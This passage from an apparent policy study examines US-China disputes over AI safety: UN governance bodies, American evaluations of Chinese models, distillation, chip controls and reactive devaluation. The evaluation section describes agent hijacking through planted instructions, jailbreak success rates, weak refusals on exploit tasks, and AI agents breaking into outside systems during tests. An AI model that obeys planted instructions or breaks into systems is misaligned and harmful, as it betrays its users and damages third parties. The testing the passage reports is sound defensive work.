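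The adopted clause gives governments slightly more to do than the zero draft, which provided only for a summary, so the clause did not simply grow weaker over time. The dispute was applicatory, since it concerned how far a discussion of AI governance should commit its participants.

### Adoption without a vote

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's president had submitted the final draft, so no government could present it as its own. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides little money for the new bodies. The Secretary-General must support them within existing resources, and states and companies may add voluntary contributions.

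American diplomats appear to have let the AI text through deliberately. According to the United Nations press summary *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American delegate demanded a vote at the same meeting on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. She cast the only vote against it, with 114 in favour and 19 abstentions. The delegation could have done the same on AI. It may have chosen not to because the clause on results was weaker, or because it considered two unfunded bodies harmless.

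Iraq's delegate, explaining the position of the Group of 77 and China, said that AI's benefits depended on a fair system of governance with equal access, and stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency. He said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility", but that nobody should mistake this for a compromise on its core priorities of capacity-building and participation. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, emphasized the Panel's scientific independence, the involvement of participants other than governments, and human rights, and said that the new bodies would particularly benefit developing countries.

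The EU thus wanted to protect the scientists and the wider public from government control, while the Group of 77 and China wanted governments, especially those of developing countries, to have more control. In the UN's summary, neither speaker mentions loss of control over AI or catastrophic misuse. Stimmer would call this norm neglect, because the two groups agreed that the UN should set up these bodies but gave different reasons. Such agreement is fragile, but the United States was the first to break with it openly.

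### The vote on the Panel's members

Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that in February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 people whom Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended for the Panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Russia and China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. Tunisia abstained, and so did Ukraine, because it objected to a Russian member. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not record a vote.

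Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said her country would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and would work with like-minded nations instead. She also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. Guterres in effect replied by describing the process, in which three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Panel includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian.

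Lovelace objected to more than the choice of members. She mainly argued that the UN should have no role in governing AI, which contested the validity of the principle behind Resolution 79/325, a principle the United States had let pass six months earlier. She did not deny that AI needs safeguards, and four months later Trump asked American companies to let the government test their models. The American government was rejecting the UN as an institution for assessing danger while pursuing its own safety commitments separately.

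Power, which mattered in the historical cases Zimmermann and colleagues studied, is a more plausible cause of Lovelace's complaint about transparency than perceived unfairness. The complaint seems to fit what they found about perceived unfairness in recent disputes, but governments that make it usually lack influence, and the United States had as many members on the Panel as the rules allow. Lovelace presented the United States as the world leader in AI, and a leader has less to gain from a shared assessment than countries that cannot examine frontier models themselves.

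Even close allies would not follow Washington in rejecting the Panel. But American companies build many of the systems that the Panel has to assess, and despite the large majority, the US government has no duty to help it.

### How Chinese diplomats talk about AI

Lovelace warned of authoritarian governments seeking to impose "controlled surveillance societies". Chinese diplomats do not state such an aim at the UN. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) studied 794 Chinese-language documents of speeches that Chinese diplomats gave there in 2024 and 2025. They used a text-analysis program to label passages by theme and counted how often two labels fell on the same passage. AI accounted for 322 of the 8,451 labelled passages.

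| Theme | Share of AI's links to other themes | Share of all passages not about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Governance | 29.4% | 7.9% |
| Security | 13.1% | 23.7% |
| Society | 8.7% | 23.9% |
| Economy | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Hegemony and the West | 1.7% | 2.9% |

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło calculated the first column of figures and concluded that China presents AI above all as a means of development. The second column, calculated from their totals, shows that Chinese diplomats talk about development so often that its link with AI is only a little stronger than expected. Governance stands out much more. It accounts for less than a tenth of the other passages but nearly a third of AI's links, which suggests that Chinese diplomats see AI chiefly as a question of who makes the rules.

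Security appears beside AI about half as often as its overall frequency would suggest. The word in the Chinese speeches is presumably *anquan* in most cases, which means both "safety" and "security". The category may therefore include wars and terrorism as well as the safety of AI systems, so the figure doesn't show how much attention AI safety received. The speeches also end in 2025, before China put human control at the centre of its diplomacy.

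Only seven passages linked AI with hegemony or the West, and adding references to the United States raised the number to eight. These counts probably understate the criticism. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło quote Foreign Minister Wang Yi saying that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony, and Fu Cong denouncing "small circles". Coders could reasonably classify much of that language as governance. When Chinese diplomats object to how other countries make rules, they seem not to name the country they have in mind. The two researchers give different totals for the hegemony category, 196 passages in their text and 232 in their table, but it is the smallest category either way.

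The study's larger claim is that China uses vague language on purpose, to attract many supporters and avoid obligations. Some evidence fits this claim. The speeches leave out surveillance, data governance and enforcement, and the 2024 definition no longer includes "privacy preserving". But counting themes cannot establish a motive, and the study has no American or European speeches for comparison. The American-led resolution is also full of phrases such as "where appropriate". Consensus among 193 governments usually requires vague wording, so showing that China was vague on purpose would take evidence that it resisted clearer wording that others would have accepted.

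### Geneva and New York in 2026

The co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, scheduled it for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. In a letter of 8 June, they reported 366 offers from almost 200 people and organizations to help lead its thematic discussions (United Nations, 2026). Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary themselves. Governments do not negotiate a joint text, and the consultations on common understandings are part of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027. A government could therefore say what it liked in Geneva without having to accept a rival's wording or defend its own.

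The Panel was more useful than its reduced mandate suggested. Negotiators had removed early warnings from the mandate but let the Panel write thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. The Panel used this power to write about the July break-in at Hugging Face. That brief came after the event, so it could not replace an early warning, but it gave all governments the same account of an accident involving American companies.

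Trump took the American objection further in his speech to the Assembly on 22 September 2026. Lovelace had objected to the UN and to the influence of authoritarian governments within it, which left room for other forms of international cooperation. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme", which is validity contestation of international AI governance itself, since no change of members or procedures would satisfy him. He still said AI should be safe, but denied other countries any say in how to make it safe.

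Speakers at the Security Council the next day mostly argued about how to apply safety norms. Bengio wanted licences and independent proof of safety, which no UN text requires, while Russia wanted each state to decide the details of human control. Kratsios accepted dialogue as long as it did not lead to global governance, a milder position than the president's. The co-facilitators had in effect already met this condition in August 2025, when they replaced negotiations on a declaration with consultations.

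Pakistan's warning about safety measures that deny countries technology was also applicatory contestation, whether or not it was aimed at American chip controls, because Pakistan accepted the need for safety measures and disputed one use of them. In the resolution of March 2024, the United States and its co-sponsors had agreed that the standard of safe AI should promote access to the technology and not hinder it, so Pakistan was asking the United States to honour a condition in its own text.

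Unlike the Assembly, the Council could make such a condition binding, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its resolutions. Binding safety rules from the UN would therefore need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. The United States has no veto in the Assembly and could not stop the Panel there, but the Assembly could not oblige it to cooperate either. The future of the Panel and the Dialogue is also uncertain. The last paragraph of resolution 79/325 leaves open whether their terms of reference will continue, and the Assembly may take up the question when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session beginning in September 2027.

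## Safety tests and theft charges used against a rival

The UN's scientific panel is allowed to summarize AI research but not to conduct its own, so a government that wants to know how dangerous a rival's model is must run its own tests. American officials have published such tests since 2025. The tests measure how software behaves under attack, and politicians then present the figures as facts about China. Chinese officials tend to respond by questioning Washington's motives rather than disputing the figures. American charges that Chinese companies copy American models led to much the same exchange. Chinese commentators also made accusations in the summer of 2026, when American models broke into outside systems during tests.

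### American tests of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1 models. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI.

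Two of the results concerned safety. The first was on agent hijacking, which means planting instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent abandons its user's task when it reads them. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. The second was on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

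Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, the center's staff called the results preliminary, acknowledged limitations in their measurements, and did not claim that any model was superior in general.

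The center went on to test other Chinese models, including one jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Chinese model and date of report | American models for comparison | Safety findings | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Far easier to hijack and jailbreak | Behind on almost every benchmark; four times as many misleading party narratives; downloads up nearly 1,000% since January |
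| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | None | Behind on hacking and software tasks; heavy censorship in Chinese; few downloads |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | None | About eight months behind; cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), July 2026 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | Resisted known hijacking attacks; weak refusals on some hacking and biology tasks | Probably the most capable open model at its release |
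| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, July 2026 (with Britain) | The strongest American models at hacking | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated break-in, against 28.5 |

The DeepSeek figures describe a real weakness, which should worry any company that lets an agent based on R1 read its email, but not all Chinese models share it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also withstood tailored attacks for longer than other open models, though not for as long as closed American ones. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack and stated no bad purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did and less often than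 other Chinese models.

The set-up favoured the American models in one respect. The center ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services with the developers' extra filters switched on. Its staff warned that a test through Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is still reasonable for an open model, because a criminal can also download the weights and remove the refusals. It is less informative for someone who uses a Chinese company's app.

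According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers turned off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so the results are not evidence that American safeguards work better than Moonshot's. K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of software attack in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest American models achieved it in 20 on average. K3 completed the simulated break-in once in ten attempts. An American official could cite this report as evidence either that China is well behind or that a Chinese company was about to give everyone a hacking tool.

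The political findings depend more on judgement, because CAISI had to decide which statements counted as party narratives and which of those were misleading. Chinese regulators regard control of political content as part of safety, so a model that keeps to the official line may pass a Chinese safety test and fail an American one for the same behaviour. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Basu expected that Chinese models might censor wherever a customer runs them, but with this model the problem mainly affects people who write in Chinese. The reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no political score.

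In 2025 the center listed prices and download counts among its main findings on DeepSeek, although neither is evidence about safety. It found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less. This had largely reversed by the following May, when CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. American strategists care about price because cheap, open models spread easily even when they are second best. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* applies this argument particularly to the Global South.

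Chinese officials who doubt the center's neutrality can point to its official duties. Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Under its new name it must also ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In NIST's list of the center's publications, the recent assessments that name a model all concern Chinese models and compare them with American ones. Even if the measurements are sound, the choice of what to measure and publish is political.

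### Chinese replies and Chinese tests

Chinese officials were questioning American motives before the center's first report. When reporters asked about DeepSeek in February 2025, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China opposed overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology (MLex, *China opposes ideological divisions, national security overreach on DeepSeek*, 2025). That June, an American official claimed that DeepSeek was helping China's military, and the defence ministry called the claim "slander and smear" (Jiang, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*, 2025). Officials can give such replies regardless of a test's results.

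Chinese institutes have also tested models, but they have not used the results to accuse a country. In July 2025 CAICT, a state research institute, assessed the risk of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine medium-risk and three low-risk but anonymized most of its test results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests also covered foreign models.

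On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time only selected security partners could use it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The center had reported four weeks earlier that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build software attacks. Z.ai may not have been responding to that finding, but its decision to delay a release on safety grounds is better evidence of a shared norm than most of the official statements.

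Three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that his warning came only weeks after OpenAI's own agents had breached Hugging Face, and that the Kimi K3 test suggests the threat may be overstated. Brockman could be right, but OpenAI's main products are closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so Chinese readers could easily dismiss his warning as commercially motivated.

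### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer questions the stronger model and turns its useful answers into training examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a typical case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and made 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Distillation is legal and common around the world, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

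The companies complained before the government did. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Fudan University (2026). Kratsios took up the complaint in a White House memo in April. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about "industrial-scale" distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies'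 strategy. The agencies also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique in AI research.

The safety argument against distillation is that the new model may acquire the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. When Kratsios made this argument, he mentioned guardrails that keep output "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This concern is about content, much like the one behind China's rules on political speech. The military argument is stronger. In AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters reports on a review of more than 80 papers and patents that shows Chinese military researchers using outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

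The center's tests only partly support the safety argument. GLM-5.2, made by one of the six accused companies, lacked some safeguards but resisted hijacking well. Users can also strip the safeguards from any open model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, however its developer trained it.

The commercial argument against distillation does not depend on any claim about danger. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that distillation lets Chinese companies create near-frontier models without paying for innovation and in breach of American laboratories' terms. Kratsios also complained about the low cost. Fudan's commentary concludes from his memo that Washington wants both the spread of AI and competition over it to serve American interests. By mixing the two arguments, American officials have made it easier for Beijing to treat the safety argument as a cover for the commercial one.

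China's Ministry of Commerce first replied in the summer, after American officials had threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. Its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), said that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones for the accusation of distillation to make sense. This argument is weak, because a developer can collect answers from existing American models throughout its own work. The ministry also said there was no evidence of distillation while calling the practice widespread in both countries, a tension that the translators at Georgetown University point out.

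China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller reply the day after the advisory, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that lets models learn from one another and helps developing countries catch up. It accused Washington of using security agencies to protect a few companies and "a monopoly on computing power", and threatened countermeasures. It also alleged a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models. The comparison is not exact, because Chinese developers publish those models for others to use, while the American companies forbid this use of theirs and Anthropic alleges fraud. But a breach of a company's terms is a commercial offence at most, and calling it a threat to national security requires a further argument.

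Chinese regulators were less absolute in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended the technique as standard but said it was open to acting against any theft, without making concrete commitments. This is applicatory contestation, because both sides rejected theft but disagreed about what counts as theft.

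Officials and industry sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress in AI. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is widespread but not how much it improves the models. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, which makes the American claim harder to accept. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Chinese government documents do not instruct companies to distil American models.

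### American break-ins as a charge against America

Chinese officials accused the United States of using AI for hacking well before the accidents of the summer. In March 2026 reports said the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of Chinese power grids. A person familiar with the Pentagon's stance defended the plan as a response to China's "lack of guardrails". Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, answered that America had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

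After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems during tests. TC260 drew a technical lesson and blamed nobody, but Zhong Yan's *Qiushi* commentary used the Hugging Face attack to judge a whole country, much as Lutnick had used the DeepSeek results. One accident at one company cannot support that judgment, and results from three DeepSeek models cannot show that foreign AI in general is dangerous.

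The commerce ministry did not mention the break-ins in its September reply on distillation, although it could easily have cited them in response. It probably held back because Trump and Xi were to meet later that month, and it offered talks on AI in the same statement.

European officials mostly treated the incidents as legal matters and opened inquiries under the AI Act. Clément Delangue's story of turning to an open Chinese model to defend Hugging Face is awkward for American officials who present Chinese models mainly as a danger, though it does not show that open models are safer overall.

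### Chip controls

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the change as an interim final rule. Foreign data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing because the chips might be diverted, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The extra licensing applies even to Singapore, which helped found Pax Silica.

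Supporters of the controls usually cite national security. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems seriously challenge American security, and says the Communist Party considers advanced AI essential to modernizing its military. Tang reports a simpler aim, to keep an edge over China. Neither reason depends on whether a model is safe. The military argument applies at least as strongly to safe models, because a well-tested model with excellent safeguards would be more useful to a foreign army than an unreliable one.

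The new rule sorts buyers by country, so a Chinese company cannot qualify for chips by passing a safety test. This makes it hard to rebut on safety grounds Beijing's view that the controls are meant to contain China. American officials could answer that keeping powerful AI from a rival's military is itself a safety measure. Chinese officials would understand the argument, since *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", but they would probably not accept it while China is denied the chips.

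The controls also contribute to the distillation dispute. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that companies short of computing power like distillation because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times. Chinese developers who cannot buy enough chips therefore have more reason to learn from American models, which could weaken the controls. Washington then has another reason to tighten them, and the commerce ministry has more material for its complaint about monopoly.

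### What would make a cross-border test credible

The center has published results that did not suit its government, which should earn it some trust. It reported that V4 Pro was cheap and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. It also committed to a set of benchmarks before testing V4 Pro, so its staff could not choose them according to the results. Reports on American models' failures in the same format would do more to build trust. Leading American companies agreed in 2026 to submit models for government testing before release, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, so the government could produce such reports if it and the companies were willing to publish them.

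Shared methods are harder to agree on. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, while the center put the lag at eight months. Part of the difference comes from benchmarks that the center keeps secret so that developers cannot train on the questions. This makes the scores more reliable, but Chinese experts cannot check them. Public tests avoid this problem. For example, a laboratory in Beijing could repeat the center's test of Kimi K3 on a software-attack benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. For secret tests, each side could write half of the questions and show them to the other only after both had run them. The international network of safety institutes has published shared practices for evaluating models, but China is not a member.

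A neutral tester would have to be technically strong and not too close to China or the United States. Britain's part in the Kimi K3 test provided a second set of experts, but Beijing is unlikely to regard a close American ally as neutral. A government may discount even an accurate result from an adversary, since people tend to rate a proposal lower when an opponent makes it. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation.

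American testers can download and examine a Chinese open model without asking permission, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American models. China's commerce ministry also complains that some American companies impose broad geographic restrictions on users. Beijing therefore cannot easily answer an American report with an equally thorough one of its own. The European Commission is better placed to examine American models because it can demand access to a model's weights under the AI Act, but Washington already suspects it of using its rules against American companies.

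## Why a rival's safety proposal is taken for strategy

Chinese officials mostly answered American model tests by questioning Washington's motives, and many Americans treat Chinese safety initiatives in the same way. A pessimist can turn this habit into a general argument that safety commitments will not spread between rivals. The argument has four premises:

1. No government can observe another government's motives.
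2. Every safety rule costs some countries more than others.
3. A government will therefore see a rival's safety proposal as strategic positioning, meaning a move made for advantage.
4. A government refuses whatever it sees as strategic positioning.

If all four premises are true, rivals will refuse each other's safety proposals however dangerous AI becomes. The argument doesn't assume that anyone is lying. Two governments that both feared a catastrophe would still turn down each other's plans to prevent it.

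### Hidden motives and visible conduct

Governments cannot observe one another's motives, and a large government seldom has a single motive, since its diplomats, security officials and technology ministries want different things. China is especially hard to read because people there risk more by criticizing policy. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". A foreigner who hears no objection to Beijing's line cannot tell whether people agree or are being cautious. Expressions of alarm about AI are also hard to interpret. Wasil and Durgin collected many from Chinese and American experts, but only from public statements, which they warn offer no insight into what policymakers discuss in private.

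However, safety rules govern conduct, which outsiders can sometimes check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the number of computing operations used in AI training and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. It assumes that the parties do not trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. If such checks worked, Washington would not need to know whether Beijing kept to a limit out of fear of AI, fear of exposure or lack of chips.

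Verification does not entirely remove doubts about motives, because a government must agree to the checks before they can reassure anyone. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect a chip-tracking system, since Washington already requires foreign data centres to identify their users to enforce its export controls. Pessimists are therefore right to doubt a rival's motives, but those doubts matter less for rules that each side can check without the other's help.

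### Unequal costs

Most safety rules burden some countries more than others. Limits on open models would fall mainly on Chinese companies, and a duty to test closed frontier models mainly on American ones. Even a rule worded the same for everyone can have unequal effects. A cap on the size of training runs would stop China from catching up with the best American models and stop the United States from using its larger supply of chips to pull further ahead, so suspicious officials in either country could describe it as a trap.

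Politicians in the United States and China fear losing ground through caution. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes an American legislator who worried that aggressive regulation would mean "ceding ground to China". It also reports that Beijing retreated from stricter safety proposals amid discussion that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Both fears concern one country restraining itself alone. A rule that slows both countries cannot put each behind the other, so these fears are partly an argument for a joint rule.

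A country that gives up more than its rival in an agreement may still be better off if the agreement prevents a disaster that would hurt both. But political scientists of the realist school, who hold that states put their power and security first, argue that governments also care about relative gains. A government may turn down a deal that helps it if the deal helps its rival more. How much this matters for AI depends on how likely officials think the disaster is, and they rarely give a number.

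### How commentators read the other powers

Plenty of evidence shows that people read rivals' proposals as positioning. Two Americans, Wong and Fedasiuk, describe China's diplomats as being on an "AI governance" offensive and its talk of inclusive development as "lofty rhetoric". Their evidence includes a Capitol Hill discussion hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, at which two leading Chinese AI experts spoke by video about China's contributions to safety. Wong and Fedasiuk would probably not have counted anything the experts could have said there as evidence of good faith.

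Similar accusations come from China. Wang Yi warns about AI and hegemony, Qing Yuan complains in *Qiushi* about "small circles" outside the UN, and Guan Jianbin is suspicious of the name "super intelligence".

Commentators in Europe suspect both China and the United States. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło thought that China's vagueness at the UN was deliberate, and Norwegian research organizations distrusted the American-backed declaration on science. Basu, a doctoral candidate at Leiden University in the Netherlands, argues that China wants global AI governance to suit its own interests, as the United States did when it shaped the rules of the internet to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies. He calls the Trump administration's present approach "unpredictable mercantilism". His comparison weakens the usual accusation of self-interest, because if every leading power promotes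 norms that suit it, we can learn little about a proposal's merit from the fact that it suits the country proposing it.

These examples cannot show how common suspicion is, because commentators who find a rival's proposal reasonable have less reason to write about it, though some do. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, a 2026 opinion article in the conservative American outlet Washington Examiner, urged Trump to negotiate an AI treaty with Xi and treated Xi's interest in joint governance as a real opening. A pessimist can still argue that rivals usually read safety proposals as positioning, but not that they always do.

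### The experiments on Soviet arms proposals

Wong and Fedasiuk may be right about China, so commentary also can't show whether distrust of a rival's proposal is prejudice or good judgement. An experiment can test this by giving people the same proposal attributed to different sources. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses reactive devaluation, an idea that the psychologist Lee Ross developed with Constance Stillinger at Stanford University during the last years of the Cold War.

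In one experiment, researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts in nuclear weapons by both superpowers. The plan was always the same, but the researchers varied who they said had proposed it. When they named President Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent of people said the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States. The share was 80 per cent when they credited unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when they named the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Compared with crediting the analysts, naming Reagan raised the share by 10 points and naming Gorbachev lowered it by 36, so distrust of the adversary mattered much more than loyalty to the president.

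Part of the effect may be sensible, since a pedestrian who knows little about missiles could reasonably assume that Gorbachev would not propose a plan that was bad for the Soviet Union. Such a plan could still be good for both sides, though. Other experiments are harder to explain this way. Stanford students rated their university's plan to sell investments linked to South Africa more highly while it was hypothetical than after the university announced it. The plan came from the university in both cases, so the students seem to have valued it less once the university was actually offering it.

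Ifat Maoz, Ross and colleagues later showed Israelis a peace proposal that the Israeli government had written. Participants rated it lower when they were told it came from Palestinians. Hawkish Israelis also thought a proposal was worse for Israel when they believed a dovish Israeli government had made it. A similar effect could operate inside the United States, where Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI safety order.

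The plan that the researchers showed pedestrians was apparently based on a real offer, Gorbachev's public proposal in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons. American officials had to respond to that offer. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, records that Gorbachev's letter surprised the Reagan administration and set off more than a month of internal debate. Reagan's reply in February dealt only with the first part of the proposal. Distrust probably delayed and narrowed the reply, but it did not end the negotiations, and in December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating their countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

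### Surveys on AI agreements

The nearest equivalent for AI is a survey experiment in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv. Between June and August 2024 they surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China. Participants chose between pairs of proposals for international AI governance that varied at random in how many countries took part, who wrote them, how strongly they would be enforced, and which problem they covered. The possible authors were the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together.

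Participants in all six countries preferred proposals written under the UN's leadership, and overall they preferred broad participation. The authorship effects were fairly small. For any single feature, roughly 40 to 55 per cent of people chose a proposal containing it, whereas changing Reagan's name to Gorbachev's moved opinion by 46 points. The two measures are not directly comparable, but people who can see how many countries will join and how the rules will be enforced may rely less on the author's name than pedestrians who are told little else. If so, negotiators could reduce reactive devaluation by publishing more detail.

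Several non-experimental surveys help to explain the preference for the UN. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Xiaojun Li, 2025) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in each country trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reports a Pew poll in 25 countries where people tended to trust their own government most to regulate AI, and the EU more than the United States or China. An intermediary might therefore make the same safety proposal easier to accept, as ASEAN did with cooperative security, though Washington is already suspicious of the EU because of its enforcement.

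Li also found in these surveys that people who consider AI beneficial and support international cooperation trust a wide range of actors more, including the rival. This weighs against the expectation that fear of AI will bring rivals together, but the finding is a correlation, and some people may simply be more trusting in general. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older American experiment that tested messages about AI competition with China. Most of the messages had little effect, but agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was 27 per cent lower among people shown a message about the risks of an arms race. Fear of a race may therefore persuade people to accept restraint without making them trust the other side.

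### Cheap statements and costly acts

Some proposals are better evidence of sincerity than others, a difference the pessimist's argument leaves out. A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would lose too much by imitating. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, distinguished acts that bring an immediate loss from acts that tie a leader's hands by making it damaging to back down later. Abandoning a half-finished training run would be an example of the first, and publicly inviting foreign inspectors an example of the second.

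In an invented example, an American official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival government sincerely wants to prevent an AI catastrophe. The rival then issues a statement of concern. Suppose 90 per cent of sincere rivals would issue such a statement, and so would 80 per cent of insincere ones, because a statement commits them to little. Out of 100 rivals, 27 of the 30 sincere ones and 56 of the 70 insincere ones would make the statement. The chance that a rival who makes it is sincere is therefore 27 out of 83, or about 33 per cent, so the official has learned almost nothing about the rival's sincerity.

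Now suppose the rival makes a sacrifice that half of sincere rivals would make but only 5 per cent of insincere ones would. Fifteen sincere rivals and 3.5 insincere ones make it, so the official's belief that the rival is sincere rises to 15 out of 18.5, or about 81 per cent. The table adds two variations, and all its numbers are invented.

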